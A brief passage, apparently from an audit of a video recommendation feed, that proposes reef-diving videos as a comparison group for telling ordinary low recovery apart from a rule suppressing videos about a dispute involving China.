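The empty column for reef diving is the most useful one to fill. If diving videos left the feed at the first swipe and recovered as little as videos about the dispute, political sensitivity would hardly be needed as an explanation. A rule against videos about the dispute would become much more plausible if diving recovered as easily as China in general, despite having no more videos or interested viewers than the dispute.
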